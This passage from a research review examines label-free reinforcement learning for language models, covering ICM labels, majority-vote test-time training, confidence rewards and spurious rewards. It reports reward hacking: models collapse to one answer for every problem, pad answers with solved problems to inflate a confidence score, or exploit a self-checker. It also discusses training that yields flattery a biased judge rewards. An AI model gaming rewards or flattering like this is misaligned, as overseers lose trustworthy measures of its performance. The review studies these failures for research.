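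Developers usually limit how much a model learns from mistaken high scores by adding a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from their starting values. The penalty slows good and bad changes alike, because it doesn't depend on which high scores are mistaken.

### A Claude assistant trained without preference labels

In the revised version of their study, Wen and colleagues used ICM's labels to train a general assistant:

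1. They took 5,000 pairs of replies and the claim that one reply was more helpful, harmless and honest than the other.
2. The base model of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the pairs.
3. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these labels to make a reward model. They made a second reward model from production-grade human labels.
4. They trained one assistant against each reward model for 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction following.
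5. Both assistants answered the prompts in RewardBench, and a production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored the answers.

The two assistants had about the same average score. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. It also learned faster, by a factor of about 2.5 on chat prompts. That could mean its reward model gave a clearer signal or rewarded habits the assistant already had.

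With Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels had been more accurate on RewardBench, so the tie is a better result for the label-free reward model than its accuracy would suggest. Memorised labels probably don't explain this, because the production data was not in Sonnet's pretraining text.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues had described a smaller version of the experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025). They trained a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A preference model based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred this label-free assistant to one trained with human labels. The label-free assistant therefore won with the weaker model but only tied with the stronger one. This would fit with stronger models learning more from good labels, but the two experiments also used different judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

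### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Other label-free methods don't use a separate reward model. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer serves as the label. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. After each update, new labels come from the updated model's solutions.

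Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem, and six end in the same wrong answer while four end in the right one. A majority-vote reward gives the six wrong solutions 1 and the four right ones 0, so every reward is the opposite of what it should be. Many training algorithms compare each reward with the group's average, here 0.6. The wrong solutions score 0.4 above it and become more likely, while the right ones score 0.6 below it and become less likely.

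He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated where this leads. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model, the best response to one round of rewards is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

If e^(1/β) is 2, each round doubles the odds of the majority answer.

| Rounds | Wrong answer | Right answer |
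|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |

A real update moves the model only part of the way towards the initial majority answer, but He and colleagues proved that repeated updates still converge on it, provided the majority never changes. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who doesn't know the correct answer would see steady progress.

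When a question has two possible answers and the model usually picks the wrong one, sampling more solutions makes the majority vote less reliable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the model gives the right answer with probability ρ below one half, a vote of m samples is wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−2m(½ − ρ)²). With ρ = 0.4, the right answer still wins a vote of ten samples about 27% of the time, counting ties as half, but a vote of 500 samples is wrong more than 99.99% of the time.

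Even so, majority-vote training can produce large gains. Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model's accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 points from majority-vote training over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, and 21.7 points from a refinement that also uses the similarity of the solutions' reasoning.

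Zuo and colleagues partly explain the gains by "lucky hits", rewards that are correct even though the majority answer is wrong. On AIME 2024, the Qwen model's initial majority answers were right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose that one of ten solutions is right, two agree on a wrong answer, and the other seven give wrong answers that are all different. The vote picks a wrong label but still correctly gives the seven a reward of 0. A weakness of this explanation is that training on such a problem reinforces only a wrong answer.

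Transfer between problems is probably more important. In one run, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its initial majority votes, which could not have happened if the model had just settled on its initial majority answer to each problem. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. But in a further test, training on problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong corrected the model's answers to two other problems. Training seems to strengthen a general tendency to give the most likely answer, which helps wherever that answer is right.

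### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded a model for confidence instead of agreement. Their measure, self-certainty, is high when the model's next-word probabilities are far from uniform. For a vocabulary of V words and probabilities pⱼ, its value at one position is

−(1/V) Σ log(V·pⱼ),

and the reward is the average over the reply. With a vocabulary of two words, probabilities of 50% and 50% give 0, while 90% and 10% give 0.51. Correctness does not enter the formula.

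The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with each of three rewards.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding self-certainty gave slightly worse results on mathematics than rewarding correct answers, but much better results on coding, which the training had not included. The researchers attribute the coding gain to rewarding the whole solution and not just the final answer.

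They also compared a fixed confidence scorer with one that changed along with the model. With the fixed scorer, the model began adding an already solved problem to its answers after about 100 updates. The easy extra text raised the confidence score, while accuracy collapsed. With the changing scorer, training remained stable throughout the test.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for majority votes: training was more stable when the votes came from the original model and stayed fixed. The two results are compatible. Each stored answer applies to only one problem, and adding text to a solution does not help it match that answer. A fixed scorer, however, can score any text, so training can find the kinds of text that it scores too highly.

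### Why self-training collapses

Shafayat and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching the majority vote among its own answers, which changed as the model trained. At its peak, accuracy on new problems roughly doubled, and with two of the three training sets it matched the accuracy reached by training on correct answers. With the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept improving it. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

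A model that answers 7 to every problem always agrees with itself, so it gets the maximum reward. Solving the problems could also produce full agreement, but that is much harder to learn when the problems are difficult.

He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent the collapse. They tuned five rewards based on agreement or confidence, using a small Qwen3 model and the same DAPO problems. Accuracy rose and then fell in nearly every setting, and the most stable combination they found still collapsed after about 1,000 updates. Majority vote and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition.

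Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 updates, while those with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. Training on one set of 32 problems improved results on other benchmarks even though nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. These results help explain why training on small test sets has worked so well.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of size. Each of N problems contributes only 1/N of the training signal, so anything the model learns about one problem alone grows slowly when N is large. A preference that affects all the answers, such as a bias towards a certain number, collects the signal from every problem at once. If it grows large enough before the model settles on separate answers, it pulls them all towards one. In a simple model of this race, the critical number of problems is about

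ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F\*/F]),

where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance and λ is how strongly the shared preference affects each answer. F is the initial pull towards each problem's own majority answer, and F\* is the strongest that pull can be. If the model starts with 60% on each preferred answer and votes with three samples, ln[F\*/F] is about 0.7. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, values chosen only for illustration, collapse begins at about 660 problems. Doubling λ reduces this to about 165.

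In this simple model, a shared preference cannot start to grow if the model already gives its preferred answers more than 79% probability. When Ding trained a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory's predictions for individual runs were poorly calibrated and underestimated collapse.

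Shafayat and colleagues found two remedies besides storing the votes. One was to stop training early, using correct answers for 1% of the problems, or about 174 labels. The other was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could pick without labels by measuring how strongly the solutions agreed. The result was comparable to training on the whole set with correct answers. Training on the easiest problems delayed reward hacking but would not help with confident mistakes, because problems where a large majority of solutions agree on a wrong answer also look easy.

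### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A rise in accuracy does not prove that the reward contained useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The table gives the resulting gains on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
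| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Such rewards mostly failed with Llama and OLMo models and sometimes lowered accuracy. Shao and colleagues also found that test-time reinforcement learning often did not improve models outside the Qwen family. This conflicts with the Llama results of Zuo and colleagues, perhaps because the two groups used different settings.

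Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendency to write solutions partly as Python code, without running it. Before this training, 65% of its solutions included code, and these were 60.9% accurate, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on spurious rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. But if both accuracies had stayed the same, even a share of 100% would have added only 11.5 points, so something else must have improved too.

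In the revised paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards can strengthen a habit the model already has. The training algorithm limits how much one update can change a word's probability, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A word that starts at 90% can never reach 1.2 times that, so only the limit on decreases affects it. Random rewards therefore favour what the model already tends to write.

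Contamination is another possible explanation, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews evidence that Qwen had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that these rewards make the model recall stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination is the cause, at least for its own training data.

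Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation if results from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) hold more widely. The study trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random words preceded by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, with rewards decided by coin toss. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and the study reports the same pattern in a Qwen and a Llama model. Neither the strings nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the ability must have been in the model already.

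### Separating elicitation from new learning

Random rewards are a useful control for label-free training because they show how much a model improves without any information about correctness. On MATH-500, random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, and majority-vote rewards gained only 5.7 points more than random ones. The effects may not be additive, but most of the improvement in this model appears to come from eliciting abilities it already had. *Spurious Rewards* recommends using such controls and testing on several model families.

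Prompting is another control. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve. Randomly labelled prompts also worked in place of ICM, which supports making this comparison.

AIME 2025 is an even harder test because its questions were published after the training data for all of Shao and colleagues' models ended. Rewarding correct answers worked clearly better there than the other rewards, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

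Correct answers may help partly by eliciting abilities the model already has, as label-free signals do, so this advantage does not prove that they teach entirely new ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training with checkable rewards changes what a model writes but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Unlike the model's own votes, however, correct answers can penalise a mistake the model makes confidently.

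He and colleagues suggest that this limit can be avoided in tasks where checking is easier than solving. A program can test code, and a proof checker can test a proof, so the reward does not get worse as the model changes. These results still count as labels, although no person has to judge each example. The researchers also had models check their own solutions to puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target. The share of correct rewards fell after about 200 updates as the model exploited the checker, but it then recovered, and actual performance kept rising. This is encouraging for arithmetic, but honesty and harmlessness have no equally simple check.

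### People write the principles and the model applies them

For these goals, Wen and colleagues propose that people write a constitution, a list of principles for the assistant, and that ICM label which of two replies follows a principle better. The method would otherwise work as in Constitutional AI. People would still decide what the assistant should value, without having to make thousands of comparisons.

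A written principle would have fixed the failure on poems about the sun, but a principle helps less when its wording is clear to its authors and the model interprets it differently. For example, the principle that an assistant should not help people cause harm could be read as forbidding an answer about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, or as allowing one because it prevents accidents. ICM could produce perfectly consistent labels under either reading.

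Wen and colleagues accept that people must still check whether the model interprets the constitution as intended. For this they suggest scalable oversight, methods that help people judge work they could not easily assess alone, such as having a model point out flaws in a reply. The 2025 post also says that ICM gives limited control over the resulting model and does not remove the need for human input.

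The labour the proposal saves therefore depends on how easily people can find misreadings. A misreading that affects ordinary requests would appear in a small sample, but checkers might miss one that affects only rare requests or tasks too difficult for them to check. Reinforcement learning would then spread the missed misreading to every similar reply.

### Faults that the judge shares

The Claude experiment provides evidence that no classification benchmark could, because it used label-free judgements to shape complete replies over a long run on realistic data, and the judgements were still useful after the model had trained against them. But 250,000 episodes may be too few to rule out a later collapse. If an episode is one reply, that number is similar to the 205,000 to 307,000 solutions that Shafayat and colleagues' model had written when its accuracy peaked. The Claude assistant had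 a separate reward model, so it would not have earned the maximum reward by repeating one fixed answer, but it could still have found replies that the reward model overrated.

The larger uncertainty is the accuracy of the Opus reward model used as the judge. It scored every category, including mathematics and code, where tests or known answers could have checked the results independently. Suppose an honest reply deserves 6 points and a flattering one 5.5, but the judge adds a point for flattery. The flattering reply then wins by 6.5 to 6. If the reward model trained on ICM's labels has the same bias, training will produce more flattery and the judge's scores will rise.

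The comparison with human labels does not remove this problem. Annotators often like flattery too, so the reward model trained on their labels could share the bias. Both assistants would then become more flattering and receive similar scores. A tie could therefore mean that the assistants are equally good or that they have the same fault. It is good evidence that ICM's labels can replace production labels for earning a high score from this judge, but weaker evidence that they produce an equally safe assistant.
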